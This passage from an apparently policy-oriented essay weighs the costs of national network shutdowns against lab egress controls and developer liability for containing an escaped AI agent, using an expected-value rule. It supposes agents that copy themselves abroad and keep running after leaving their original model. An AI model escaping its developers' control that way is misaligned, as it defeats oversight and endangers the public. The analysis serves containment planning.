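The last row describes a national shutdown in a country with an economy the size of America's, and the one-tenth loss is a guess. The daily cost makes the biggest difference in the table, but a government could estimate it fairly well once it knew which network it meant to cut. It would have much less evidence for estimating Δp, the product of the probability that the agent would otherwise cause the catastrophe and the probability that the restriction would prevent it.

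Suppose the first is 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 10. The restriction then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $1 billion. That easily justifies the $55 million restriction but not the $115 billion one. If the restriction would work only one time in 1,000, because the agent already has copies abroad, the benefit falls to $10 million, which is less than even the cheaper restriction costs. For any given network, then, whether a restriction is worth its cost depends mostly on whether it would work.

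The rule is easy to abuse. If *L* is human extinction, even a tiny, unprovable Δp can justify almost any restriction. The authorities should therefore ask how much a restriction lowers the risk beyond what less disruptive measures would achieve. For example, stopping the model on its developer's machines might reduce the risk nearly as much as a shutdown, with almost no disruption to the public. Δp can also be negative if the restriction keeps patches from reaching vulnerable machines or stops defenders from working together.

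The rule also doesn't account for rights or for who bears the loss. A shutdown that satisfies it could still be unacceptable if it hid a massacre.

### Who pays

A laboratory pays for its own egress controls. OpenAI's September pause may have made customers wait longer for a new model, but it did not take any banks or hospitals offline. A national filter or shutdown burdens people who had no part in building the agent and no say in the decision. Italy, for example, does not compensate internet providers for maintaining a growing list of blocks against football piracy.

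Italian copyright holders have little reason to use blocks sparingly, because they get the benefit while most of the harm falls on others. A developer pays to isolate its agents, but most of the benefit goes to outsiders whom those agents might otherwise attack, so it will tend to spend less on egress controls than would be best for everyone. A government that wants to avoid shutdowns therefore has a good reason to require strong egress controls in laboratories instead of leaving them to each company's judgement.

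Making developers liable for any shutdown their agents cause would have a similar effect. But few developers could pay $115 billion for a two-week national shutdown, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has no reason to care how large the bill is. The government would also have to prove whose agent caused the shutdown, which could be difficult if a copy had stopped using its original model.
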